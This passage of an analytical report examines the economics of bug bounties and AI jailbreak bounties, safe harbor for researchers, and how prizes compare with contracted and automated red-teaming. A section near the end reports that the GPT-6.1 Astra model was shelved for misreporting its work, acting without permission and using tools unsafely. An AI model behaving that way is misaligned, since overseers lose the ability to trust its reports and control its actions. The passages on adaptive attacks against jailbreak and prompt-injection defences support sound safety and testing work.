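Wang and colleagues suggest another reason: testers may already have been finding most of the easy bugs. More money can't produce many more of those, but it can persuade a skilled person to spend a month on a hard target. This seems plausible. High-merit reports climbed steadily after July instead of jumping that month, which fits with testers starting longer searches that summer.

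Some of the increase in high-merit reports may be due to better writing, though. According to TechRadar, Google's new terms multiplied the reward by 1.5 for a report of exceptional quality. This gave testers a reason to write better reports about bugs they would have found anyway.

The calculation also has a problem with how it measures rewards. Wang and colleagues used the average amount that Google paid, which depends on what people find as well as on the posted rewards. Suppose a bounty always pays $1,000 for a minor bug and $10,000 for a serious one. If serious bugs go from 1% to 7% of the total, the average payment rises by about 50%, although the posted rewards haven't changed. Something like this may have happened in the comparison bounties, where the average payment rose from $1,783 to $3,142. Google (2025) reports that total payouts in the abuse bounty alone grew by 40% in 2024.

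Measured against the posted top reward, which rose by 222%, the elasticity for the highest-impact targets is about 4 instead of 7.24. That is still a strong response, but neither figure is a reliable basis for predicting what another increase would do. Later in 2025, testers found fewer high-merit bugs and fewer bugs in the highest-impact targets, possibly because they had already found the more accessible ones.

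### Who found the extra bugs

Testers who had taken part before the increase, whom Wang and colleagues call veterans, found fewer bugs overall in the second half of 2024 than in the first. Some testers always stop taking part, and the drop was no larger than usual. But veterans found more high-merit bugs and more bugs in the highest-impact targets, so they seem to have shifted their effort toward bugs that paid more.

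Newcomers accounted for more of the overall growth. The number of people sending a first report each month didn't rise noticeably, and most newcomers still never found a valid bug. The difference was a small group of very productive newcomers. Several of them found more bugs in their first six months than newcomers usually had, so no single person explains the result.

The study can't show where these people came from. They may have been more experienced, or worked longer hours because the reward was higher. They may also have left another company's bounty, which would benefit Google more than everyone else, since the other company would miss some of the bugs they used to report. Wang and colleagues know of no other large bounty that had a major increase during the period, so Google's became more attractive relative to its rivals'. If every company matched an increase, each would probably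 attract fewer new people.

Wang and colleagues think the results reflect two kinds of tester. Some people come across a bug while using a product for work and report it if the payment is worth the effort of writing it up. A much larger reward hardly affects them because they weren't searching for bugs. Others look for bugs as a main source of income and compare the rewards for different targets.

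Google's later figures loosely fit this pattern. The company paid a record total of over $17 million across all its bounties in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The total rose sharply, but the number of people paid rose by only 13%, to 747, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. These totals cover many programmes, which also changed in other ways, so they can't confirm the effect of the 2024 increase.

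### Why an earlier study found little response

Before the Google study, the main evidence suggested that higher rewards make little difference to the number of reports. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) analysed more than 3,800 monthly records from bounties on HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020, and estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme. In its main model, a programme that doubles its average reward can expect about one extra valid report every two months, an increase of about 14% on the median programme's four a month.

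Sridhar and Ng think this estimate is probably too low because they couldn't control for how serious the bugs were. Serious bugs earn higher rewards and take longer to find, so a month in which testers concentrate on them may show high rewards and few reports, even if the high rewards are what attracted the testers. Companies may also raise rewards because reports are drying up, which would make generous programmes look less effective than they are. Sridhar and Ng corrected statistically for this kind of two-way influence in other variables, such as how quickly a company fixes bugs, but not in the reward itself. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in showing that companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties.

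The two studies agree more than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs is close to the top of Sridhar and Ng's range. The studies differ only on the most valuable bugs, which Sridhar and Ng couldn't separate from the rest. The median reward in their data was $367, while Google paid an average of $7,417 for a bug in its highest-impact targets even before the increase.

A large response to higher rewards can also be easy to miss in the total if it involves only a few bugs. The tenfold increase in the highest-impact targets added three bugs a month to a programme that was already receiving about 37, a rise of about 8%.

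HackerOne's programme managers described the same split to Sridhar and Ng. They believed that new testers care little about the reward because they want experience and exposure, while the best testers have other options and respond more to the size of the reward. Oyama and colleagues report that the maintainer of curl, a software project that later closed its bounty, thought a lower reward would make the work less appealing to some of the most skilled professionals.

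A developer could therefore get plenty of minor reports with a low reward, and might get more serious ones with a high reward. Doubling every reward would be wasteful, because much of the money would go to people who would have reported the same minor bugs for half as much.

### The cost of one more high-merit report

Google's average payment for a high-merit report rose from $5,064 to $11,567. Before the increase, it paid about $7,600 a month for 1.5 of these reports. Afterwards, it paid roughly $65,500 a month for about 5.7. The extra $57,900 a month bought about 4.2 more reports, so each additional report cost about $13,900.

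This is more than the average payment because Google also paid the higher rate for reports it would have received anyway. In general, if R₀ is the old reward, R₁ is the new one and η is the elasticity, the cost of one extra report is

R₁ + R₀/η

The cost of each extra report has two parts. The first is the reward for that report. The second is the extra money paid for reports that would have arrived at the old reward, divided among the new ones. For Google's high-merit reports, the second part is only about $2,300 because the elasticity is high. If a bounty instead doubled its reward from $5,000 to $10,000 and the elasticity were 0.2, each extra report would cost $35,000, including $25,000 in higher payments for reports that would have arrived anyway.

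Google's estimated cost for an extra high-merit report depends on the elasticity, which is uncertain. The cost would be about $18,800 at an elasticity of 0.70, the low end of the confidence interval, and about $12,100 at 9.00, the high end. This range is fairly narrow because most of the cost is the reward itself.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the higher rewards caused the increase in high-merit reports. If half of the additional reports would have arrived anyway, Google paid about $22,800 for each of the others. A developer that assumes the rewards caused the whole increase could easily underestimate the cost of each report gained.

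The calculation also leaves out what Google paid for other bugs. If the new rewards added an average of $1,000 to the payment for each of the roughly 35 other bugs Google was already receiving every month, each extra high-merit report would cost about $8,400 more. But if the new rewards also brought in more ordinary bugs, counting all of that money toward the high-merit reports would overstate their cost.

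Staff time would add to the cost. Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google don't lead to a confirmed bug, but someone still has to read them. The study counts only confirmed bugs, so it can't show whether the higher rewards attracted more bad reports. A company with little staff time to spare might find the increase much less worthwhile than Google did.

### Does this apply to jailbreaks?

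Skilled people move towards hard targets when the reward justifies the time, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI bounties. A universal jailbreak is more like a bug in Google's highest-impact targets than a typical bug reported on HackerOne, since few people can find one and it may take them many hours. OpenAI's decision to double its biology reward could therefore have a larger effect than Sridhar and Ng's average suggests.

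Google's bounty was open to anyone, so productive newcomers could start as soon as they noticed the higher reward. But OpenAI and Anthropic select their biology testers, so they may need to admit more people to get the same benefit.

A higher reward for one kind of flaw can draw effort away from another. If OpenAI's $50,000 biology reward leads testers to spend less time on hijacking agents, for which it pays at most $7,500, the company may learn more about biology risks and less about flaws in its agents. Google's veterans found more valuable bugs but fewer bugs overall, which was probably a good trade because the bugs they gave up were mostly less important. A developer can't assume the trade is good when both kinds of flaw could do serious harm.

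The effect of a higher reward also depends on the payment rules. Google pays for each distinct bug, so a higher reward can bring in ten times as many. If a developer pays only the first person to find a universal jailbreak, it will get at most one paid report, however high the reward. Raising the reward might still bring that report several weeks sooner, and the developer could see an increase in the hours testers spend before it sees any change in successful attacks.

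AI tools may also have changed how researchers respond to higher rewards since 2024. The tools can make bugs easier to find, which would bring in more reports even at the old rewards. SecurityWeek reports that Google has since reworked its Chrome and Android bounties because of these tools, and that the Android program now prioritizes kinds of flaws that are harder for AI to detect. Jailbreak testers may have similar help, so an elasticity from 2024 could overstate or understate their response to higher rewards.

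Among AI developers, Google also comes closest to providing such data. TechRadar reports that Google's dedicated AI bounty, which opened in 2025 and covers problems such as prompt injection, paid $350,000 in its first year, bringing the company's total AI-related payouts to $890,000. These totals show that people report AI flaws for money, but they don't include a before-and-after comparison of rewards.

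New targets may also help. In Wang and colleagues' data, high-merit bugs increased in the comparison bounties in 2025, mostly because Google had added AI products to the abuse programme. These newer products probably had more undiscovered flaws. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes receive fewer reports as they age, and suggest that adding more software to test could offset some of the decline. An AI developer might therefore gain as much by opening a new model to testers as by raising the reward for an old one.

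The top rewards in Anthropic's classifier bounties have ranged from $15,000 to $35,000, but the system under attack changed each time, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Outsiders can't make the comparison for the current biology bounties either, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the number of valid reports.

Even the companies may have too few successes to measure how much the reward affects their number. Suppose a bounty receives two universal jailbreaks in one year, doubles its reward, and receives four the next. If the reward had no effect and each of the six jailbreaks was equally likely to fall in either year, there would still be a 34% chance of at least four in the second. A developer could learn more by recording how long people spend on each of two targets, then raising the reward for only one.

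## What testers and programme managers report

Bug hunters, who search ordinary software for flaws, say they care most about money and learning. Their biggest complaints are slow replies and disputed decisions. There is less evidence about people who red-team AI models, many of whom have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

### Why people hunt for bugs

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed bug hunters twice for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*. In the first survey, 56 hunters listed everything that affected their work. In the second, 159 hunters, mostly men under 30, rated 54 factors drawn from those lists. The researchers also interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

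They converted the ratings into scores. If two benefits score a and b, the chance that a hunter ranks the first above the second is a/(a + b). The last column gives this chance for money against each other benefit.

| Benefit of bug hunting | Score | Chance that a hunter ranks money higher |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 | 62% |
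| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Helping others | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 0.013 | 94% |

The low score for reputation surprised the researchers, and it depends partly on how they asked. When hunters made their own lists, 14 mentioned reputation and four mentioned legal protection, but when asked to rate both, they rated legal protection much higher. Akgul and colleagues suggest that hunters mostly notice legal protection when it is missing.

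When bug hunters choose between programmes, they rate scope above the reward. Scope means what they may attack and which flaws count. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gives them more places to find a bug. One preferred a programme they knew well, even with modest rewards, because they expected to find more bugs there. OpenAI's biology bounty may put off these hunters because its scope is very narrow, though its reward is high.

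These ratings don't measure how much harder hunters would work for a larger reward. Google's records from its 2024 reward increase are better evidence of that. The survey also mostly left out people who had given up bug hunting, because the researchers found most of their participants by contacting 586 hunters with recent public bug reports. It wasn't limited to top earners, though. Of the 115 people who gave their income from bounties, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year.

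### People who attack AI models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm models could do. Their jobs ranged from senior research scientist to inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked them to suggest others. This works well for finding enthusiasts, but it would miss people who attack models quietly, whether for pay or to commit crimes. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out and before OpenAI opened its first bounty. They therefore can't show how many of these people would have wanted a prize, or how a $50,000 reward would have changed what they did.

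Sharing results was a large part of red-teaming. Inie and colleagues include it in their working definition, and many early jailbreaks appeared on Twitter and Reddit. A private bounty doesn't allow sharing, so someone who once attacked chatbots for free and posted the results may want money to do the same work without posting them.

### Slow replies and disputed decisions

Bug hunters rated slow or missing replies as their biggest problem, just ahead of decisions they disagreed with, such as a lower severity grade than they expected. Of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment. Five suspected that companies sometimes trick hunters to avoid paying them. One described companies that fix the bug, lower its severity and then stop answering.

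The researchers didn't hear the companies' side of these disputes, and some may have been honest disagreements. Nine interviewees also blamed other hunters, mostly for unclear reports. One admitted sometimes submitting bugs without reading all the rules. Still, a hunter who merely expects unfair treatment may stop reporting. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible bug if it could lead to an argument about scope.

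Bounty platforms such as HackerOne offer to mediate disputes, but they generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five positively. Some of the critics thought platforms favour the companies that pay them. AI testers may have even less recourse when the developer paying the bounty also judges their jailbreaks using a secret rubric.

People who file reports told Longpre and colleagues, during the research for *FLARE-AI*, that they wanted short, simple forms, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Existing forms range from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on one run by MITRE, a US research organisation. A short form probably brings in more reports but leads to more follow-up questions, which could add to the delays that hunters dislike.

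### What testers agree to keep secret

Anthropic and OpenAI both require a non-disclosure agreement for their biology bounties. Anthropic's covers all jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic judges jailbreaks "based on our sole criteria and discretion", and submitted data "may be used, stored, shared, and/or published by Anthropic indefinitely". OpenAI can pay for partial success "at our discretion". OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement how it would use submitted data, though the agreement may cover this.

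There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A working biology jailbreak and the answers it produces can both help people cause serious harm, and publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it would let others copy it. The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is harder to justify, but there is some reason for it, since a close variant may still work after the fix.

Some of the restrictions have less to do with dangerous content. Anthropic's participants can't reveal who else is taking part, which makes it harder for them to compare how the company graded similar reports. Anthropic can publish a tester's findings, but the tester can't publish them without permission, even to dispute Anthropic's account.

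Secrecy also makes it harder for testers to learn from each other. In Akgul and colleagues' interviews, 18 of the 24 hunters said they learned from published bug reports. Hunters rated access to these reports among the most useful things a platform offers, yet they cared little whether a particular programme allowed publication. So one company can keep its reports secret without losing many testers, but if every company does this, new testers have much less to learn from.

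A delay before publication could help. Two of the AI bias contests that Kucenko and colleagues reviewed, including Twitter's, let participants publish their findings after a set time without further approval. Those contests dealt with much less dangerous material, and a biology jailbreak might be unsafe to publish even a year later. But a developer could still publish how many people took part, how long they spent, how many valid reports they sent and how quickly it replied. Anthropic has released some of these figures for its classifier bounties. A developer could also let testers comment on how it treated them, provided they left out the jailbreak technique and the answers it produced.

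### Legal protection for testers

Testers accepted into a company's bounty have permission to attack its model. Other researchers who try the same thing may be breaking the company's terms of service, and the company could close their accounts or, in theory, sue them. Many researchers therefore want a safe harbor, a promise that a company won't punish people who test its products in good faith and follow published rules.

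Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. The companies that mention AI flaws are often large model developers with more detailed policies in general, so the difference doesn't show that concern about AI makes a company more likely to protect researchers.

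A safe harbor may not cover jailbreaks. Eleven of the policies mentioned them, but only three accepted them as valid flaws. Google argued that stopping every jailbreak may be impossible and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The second argument makes sense for rude language but not for weapons advice, where the main victims are other people.

Written policies don't always show what companies do. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but Piao and colleagues note that it has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. A company could also promise quick replies and fail to send them. For private bounties, the study gives only a count, because their scope isn't public.

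An earlier proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), addressed the threat to researchers directly. They reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and drew on their own experience and conversations with colleagues. They reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning, the account of an artist who studied whether its image generator copied existing work. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects, because they often need the same account.

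The researchers acknowledge that their sample was skewed because it left out people who had avoided the work altogether, perhaps for fear of the consequences. They also withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check whether each company acted unfairly. The review covers policies from early 2024, some of which have probably changed.

They proposed two promises:

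- **Legal safe harbor:** the company won't sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. These would require them to protect other users' data, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days.
- **Technical safe harbor:** the company will try not to suspend researchers' accounts and will restore any it suspends by mistake. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could review suspensions afterwards.

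Someone other than the company would make the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both kept that decision for themselves. Researchers get little reassurance from a company that can withdraw its protection whenever it dislikes a finding.

One objection is that attackers would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who breaks the rules would lose it. That works reasonably well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for dangerous biology, because someone who has obtained an answer would still know it after an investigation. A company could keep its classifiers running while promising not to ban the people who test them. It could also require advance approval for the most dangerous subjects.

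The legal promise would place little burden on a company. OpenAI extended its own safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But a company can't protect researchers from criminal charges, and some images are illegal to generate even as a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to provide guidance or protection for this kind of testing.

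### Telling every affected developer

Because developers rarely pass reports on to one another, a tester who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to report it to each one separately. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted for *FLARE-AI* didn't know about the ways to report flaws, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Only three of the 12 reporting systems *FLARE-AI* reviewed allowed anonymous reports.

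Their alternative is a single online form with six required fields and up to 24 optional ones. It turns the answers into a standard machine-readable file. The tester can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases. The system doesn't store reports by default, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a large collection of unfixed flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design.

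The form could save testers a lot of repeated work, but its creators haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Developers still have to read the reports and act on them.

Non-disclosure agreements are a bigger obstacle, because someone who finds a jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty can't use the form to warn OpenAI unless Anthropic agrees. Developers could fix this by allowing confidential reports to other affected developers, or by passing on the reports themselves. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, attacks that beat a strong model often worked on weaker ones, so sharing reports would probably help. However, the developer with the safest model would have the least to gain from sharing.

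### AI-written reports and new entry rules

Bounty managers also receive many poor reports written with AI. According to Oyama and colleagues, Bugcrowd, one of the largest bounty platforms, reported that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. With that growth, a queue of 100 reports would become 434. If 20 of the original reports were valid and all the extra ones were worthless, the valid share would fall from 20% to under 5%. At 30 minutes per report, staff would spend almost 11 hours on review for each valid finding, up from two and a half.

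The real effect may have been smaller, because the figure doesn't show how many of the extra reports were bad. AI can also help people find real flaws. But curl received so many poor reports that it closed its bounty.

Oyama and colleagues describe several new rules, besides the deposits and daily limits that some platforms have introduced:

| Programme or platform | Rule | Who it affects most |
|---|---|---|
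| GitHub, May 2026 | Each report needs a working demonstration | Everyone |
| Bugcrowd, March 2026 | Permanent ban for sending many low-effort reports | People who send reports in bulk |
| Code4rena | Tighter limits for people with few valid reports | Newcomers and weak testers |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | No reports from people without a track record | Newcomers |

The Node.js rule is the harshest because newcomers need valid reports to enter but have to earn them somewhere else first. If most programmes adopted the same rule, newcomers would have few places to start. In the economic model of entry barriers, a developer can lose more from the reports it never receives than it saves on checking.

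Programmes can also demand too much proof. GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. AI developers could create a similar problem if they pay for jailbreaks only after seeing a complete harmful answer, because testers would then have a reason to extract more dangerous information than they need to show that the safeguard failed.

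A working demonstration should still filter out many bad jailbreak reports, since staff can rerun the prompt. It won't filter out reports in which the model's answer looks dangerous but is wrong. Checking the answer takes someone who knows biology, and their time is expensive.

Some programmes accept AI help but set conditions. Piao and colleagues found one policy that requires people to say if they used AI to write a report. Kahn reports that in Gray Swan's latest contest, a person must supervise each AI agent under test, and anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour faces a ban. Staff still have to check whether each report is any good, because neither rule screens for quality.

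### The supply of skilled testers

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, blames the move from chatbots to agents for a shrinking pool of testers. He told Kahn that the company's online community still grew to about 15,000 people, but would have declined without a lot of work to keep members interested. Membership is a poor measure of active testers, because people can stay in a chat group for years without entering a contest.

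Participation figures give his account some support. Gray Swan's autumn 2024 contest attracted 631 people, while its late-2025 contest, with the same $40,000 prize pool, attracted 464, about a quarter fewer. But the two contests had different tasks, and the spring 2025 contest drew almost 2,000 people with more than four times the prize money. The number of entrants clearly isn't fixed, although a bigger prize may attract many people who have little chance of winning.

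Fredrikson also has a business reason to describe skilled testers as scarce, because his company supplies them to AI developers. But he thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan has added beginner challenges that stay open between contests, and certificates that people can use to show their skills. It invites the best performers to work on private tests, some of which use models without the usual safeguards and require a non-disclosure agreement.

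This gives a chance to unknown testers whom an application form might exclude. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their affiliation and experience, so the lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original platform might not have looked like a promising candidate. A developer could reduce the risk of missing such people by running open contests on harmless tasks, then inviting the best performers to test its biology safeguards.

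## How prizes compare with contracted, in-house and automated testing

A developer with another $50,000 for testing could raise a prize, hire experts, give its own staff more time or run more automated attacks. Nobody seems to have published a study that spends the same amount on each and counts the serious flaws each finds. The best evidence comes from tests that compared people with automated attacks on similar targets. People did better in 2025, but in 2026 OpenAI reported that its automated attacker did far better than people. Both tests were about hijacking agents, so they provide little evidence about biology jailbreaks or the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve a model in September 2026.

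### What an extra dollar buys

Spending slightly more on contractors buys slightly more of their time. A slightly larger prize probably attracts no extra work, although adding $25,000 might persuade a skilled tester to spend a month on the problem. Automated testing can be expensive to set up, but each additional attempt then requires only computing and staff time to check the results.

The clearest price comparison comes from software security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested AI agents against professionals who break into networks with the owner's permission. One agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional.

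A more expensive version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, or about $650 more over 16 hours, and found about as many flaws. The agents and the professionals also missed different flaws. ARTEMIS found one in an old server that no professional found, partly because modern browsers wouldn't load the server's page and ARTEMIS works through text commands. Relying on text commands hurt it on another target, though.

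The table shows roughly what $10,000 would buy at the prices in this and earlier studies.

| Spending | What $10,000 buys | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Professional penetration testers | About 170 hours | Leaves out a firm's overheads |
| ARTEMIS, cheaper version | About 550 hours | Leaves out the cost of building it |
| Prizes in Anthropic's public contest | About 670 hours | An average, so another $10,000 might have bought much less |
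| Google's higher software rewards | About 0.7 of a high-merit report | Assumes the rewards caused the whole increase |

An hour of a beginner's time in a contest is worth less than an hour of a professional's, so the third row is worse value for money than it looks. The Google row is the only one with an estimate of the cost of an additional finding, and that estimate is for software bugs.

Much of the case for automation rests on argument rather than measurement. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that manual red-teaming is slow, expensive and hard to scale, and favours combining human experts with automated tools. That is reasonable advice, but a developer can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between the two.

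### What OpenAI gets from outside experts

OpenAI chooses contracted testers to fit the risks it expects from a particular model. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then add their own. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned about misinformation and bias.

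The instructions to experts can be open-ended, which is hard to arrange in a bounty. An expert can report that something seems wrong even if it breaks no existing rule, and OpenAI then has to decide whether to write a new rule.

Testers may get a model at any of four stages: before OpenAI adds safeguards, with some of them, with nearly all of them, or after release. Testing a model without safeguards shows what an attacker might get if every safeguard failed, but the model can be awkward to use and may seem less capable than the finished version. Even a nearly complete model may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the released product. Bounties on released products mostly test the last stage, so they reveal less about what the model could do without its safeguards.

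Some findings depended on professional knowledge, such as scientists' assessments of how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Others came from looking for gaps in safeguards. Testers found a category of requests that got past DALL-E's protections against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those protections before deployment.

OpenAI also reuses what testers write. After testers found weaknesses in DALL-E 3, the company used GPT-4 to generate similar prompts and built automated tests from them. Reuse can make expert testing cheaper as long as the prompts remain useful. For example, if an expert charges $1,000 a day and writes ten useful prompts a day, and OpenAI runs each on 20 later versions, each use costs $5.

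OpenAI admits that contracted testing takes a lot of money and staff time, that reading disturbing material can harm testers, and that a leaked technique can help attackers. As models improve, testers also need more expertise to tell whether an answer is dangerous. All four authors worked at OpenAI, and they give selected examples instead of the cost of finding each flaw. Their account therefore shows that contracted testing can find important problems, but not that it finds them more cheaply than a prize would.

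### People against automated attacks

Old attacks are a poor test of a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had stopped almost every attack in their original published tests, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

In a contest with more than 500 participants, the top seven shared $14,600, and whoever found the shortest successful attack on a challenge won another $200. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while a fixed set of old attacks never worked.

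The researchers could compare people with an automated search on 29 of these scenarios. The search made up to 800 attempts on each and succeeded in about 20 of them (69%). Three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The group's 100% success rate is therefore largely due to its size. Hundreds of people could try each scenario and only one had to succeed, while the search ran only once. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a scenario where one run fails is likely to be hard for the next. Nasr and colleagues also note that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

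By July 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it had trained against a varied group of defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted and still finished its original task. GPT-Red could try a draft attack on its target, see the result and revise it, much as a human tester would.

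OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human participants, according to IT Brief UK. Even GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the human participants when it could submit only one attack.

OpenAI's 13% figure probably understates what a contest can find. Participants in the original contest, as a group, broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios, so the 13% must measure something else, perhaps how often a typical human attack worked in OpenAI's replica. It isn't comparable with the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' contest, where one success by anyone was enough. OpenAI also built the attacker, ran the test and has a commercial interest in the result.

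Still, a lead of 84% to 13% is large, and OpenAI has put GPT-Red to use. IT Brief UK reports that GPT-Red found a new type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol resists 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but this is weaker evidence of general robustness because the company trained the model against GPT-Red. A model can learn to resist one attacker's methods and still be vulnerable to others. A contest could check for this. If people easily break a model that GPT-Red can't, the developer learns that its automated testing misses some attacks.

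OpenAI still needs people for attacks that use images or span several messages, according to *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a reposted news article. OpenAI doesn't plan to release GPT-Red, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

GPT-Red's cost per flaw can't be calculated either, because Wallace and colleagues give no price for the computing. They say only that it was on the same scale as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. If it cost $10 million, OpenAI could have paid 200 full biology rewards instead. At that price, each useful attack would have cost $1,000 if GPT-Red found 10,000 of them, and $10 if it found a million. Unlike a small developer, a company that trains many models can spread that cost across them.

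Prizes can also complement other kinds of testing. Participants in one of Anthropic's bounties missed universal jailbreaks that other experts found. An earlier bounty exposed a software fault that a narrower test could have missed.

### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's internal tests found problems that a prize would have been unlikely to reveal. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

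According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model didn't accurately report what it had done in some tests. It could also carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. But it had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described a trade-off, because an agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also ignore limits.

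If OpenAI had offered early access, a bounty hunter could have found an example of this behaviour, but one example wouldn't have shown that the new model was worse than the old one. Suppose the old model misreports its work in 1% of tasks and the new one in 2%. A bounty would collect examples from both. To detect the difference reliably, a developer would need to run about 2,300 ordinary tasks on each model, which should produce about 23 false reports from the old model and 46 from the new one. This work suits staff or contractors with a fixed set of tasks, and it doesn't require anyone to attack the models.

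Outsiders know little about how OpenAI made the decision. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original news report didn't name. The case shows that internal testing can stop a release, but not how often such tests miss a problem or how often a company finds one and releases the model anyway.

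### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI now uses AI agents to continuously search its own software for flaws, in an operation it calls the Defense Factory. The agents list the company's systems, look for weaknesses, try to reproduce them in isolated copies, find the responsible team and draft fixes. People review important changes.

The operation grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 people covered over 100 service areas, according to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. If 250 people each cost $1,500 that day, the labour cost $375,000, or about $7,100 per issue. This is far more than the $591 average reward Quinn found in OpenAI's security bounty, but it includes repairs and covers only the more serious issues. Some of the 53 may also have been in the backlog already, and many people were doing other work,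 such as mapping systems.

Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5%. Some of those they couldn't reproduce may have been real, since the isolated copies didn't always work properly. After this check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%, or about eight in every 1,000 confirmed findings. OpenAI hasn't published the total number of findings or the computing cost, both needed for a proper comparison with its bounty.

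OpenAI also plans to work with an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, whose experts will look for weaknesses and check repairs alongside OpenAI's teams. OpenAI announced the plan on 2 November 2026 and had published no results at the time, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). If OpenAI publishes what the agents, the firm and the bounty hunters each find, and at what cost, outsiders could compare the three on the same systems.

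### Does cheap search make a prize less valuable?

Automated search leaves fewer flaws for bounty hunters, which makes finding one harder. Suppose a tester who works evenings for a month has a 15% chance of finding a flaw that earns a $10,000 bounty, for an expected $1,500. If automated search removes two-thirds of the flaws, the chance falls to about 5%, and the developer would have to offer $30,000 to keep the tester's expected earnings the same. The developer would then spend the same total on bounties for a third as many flaws.

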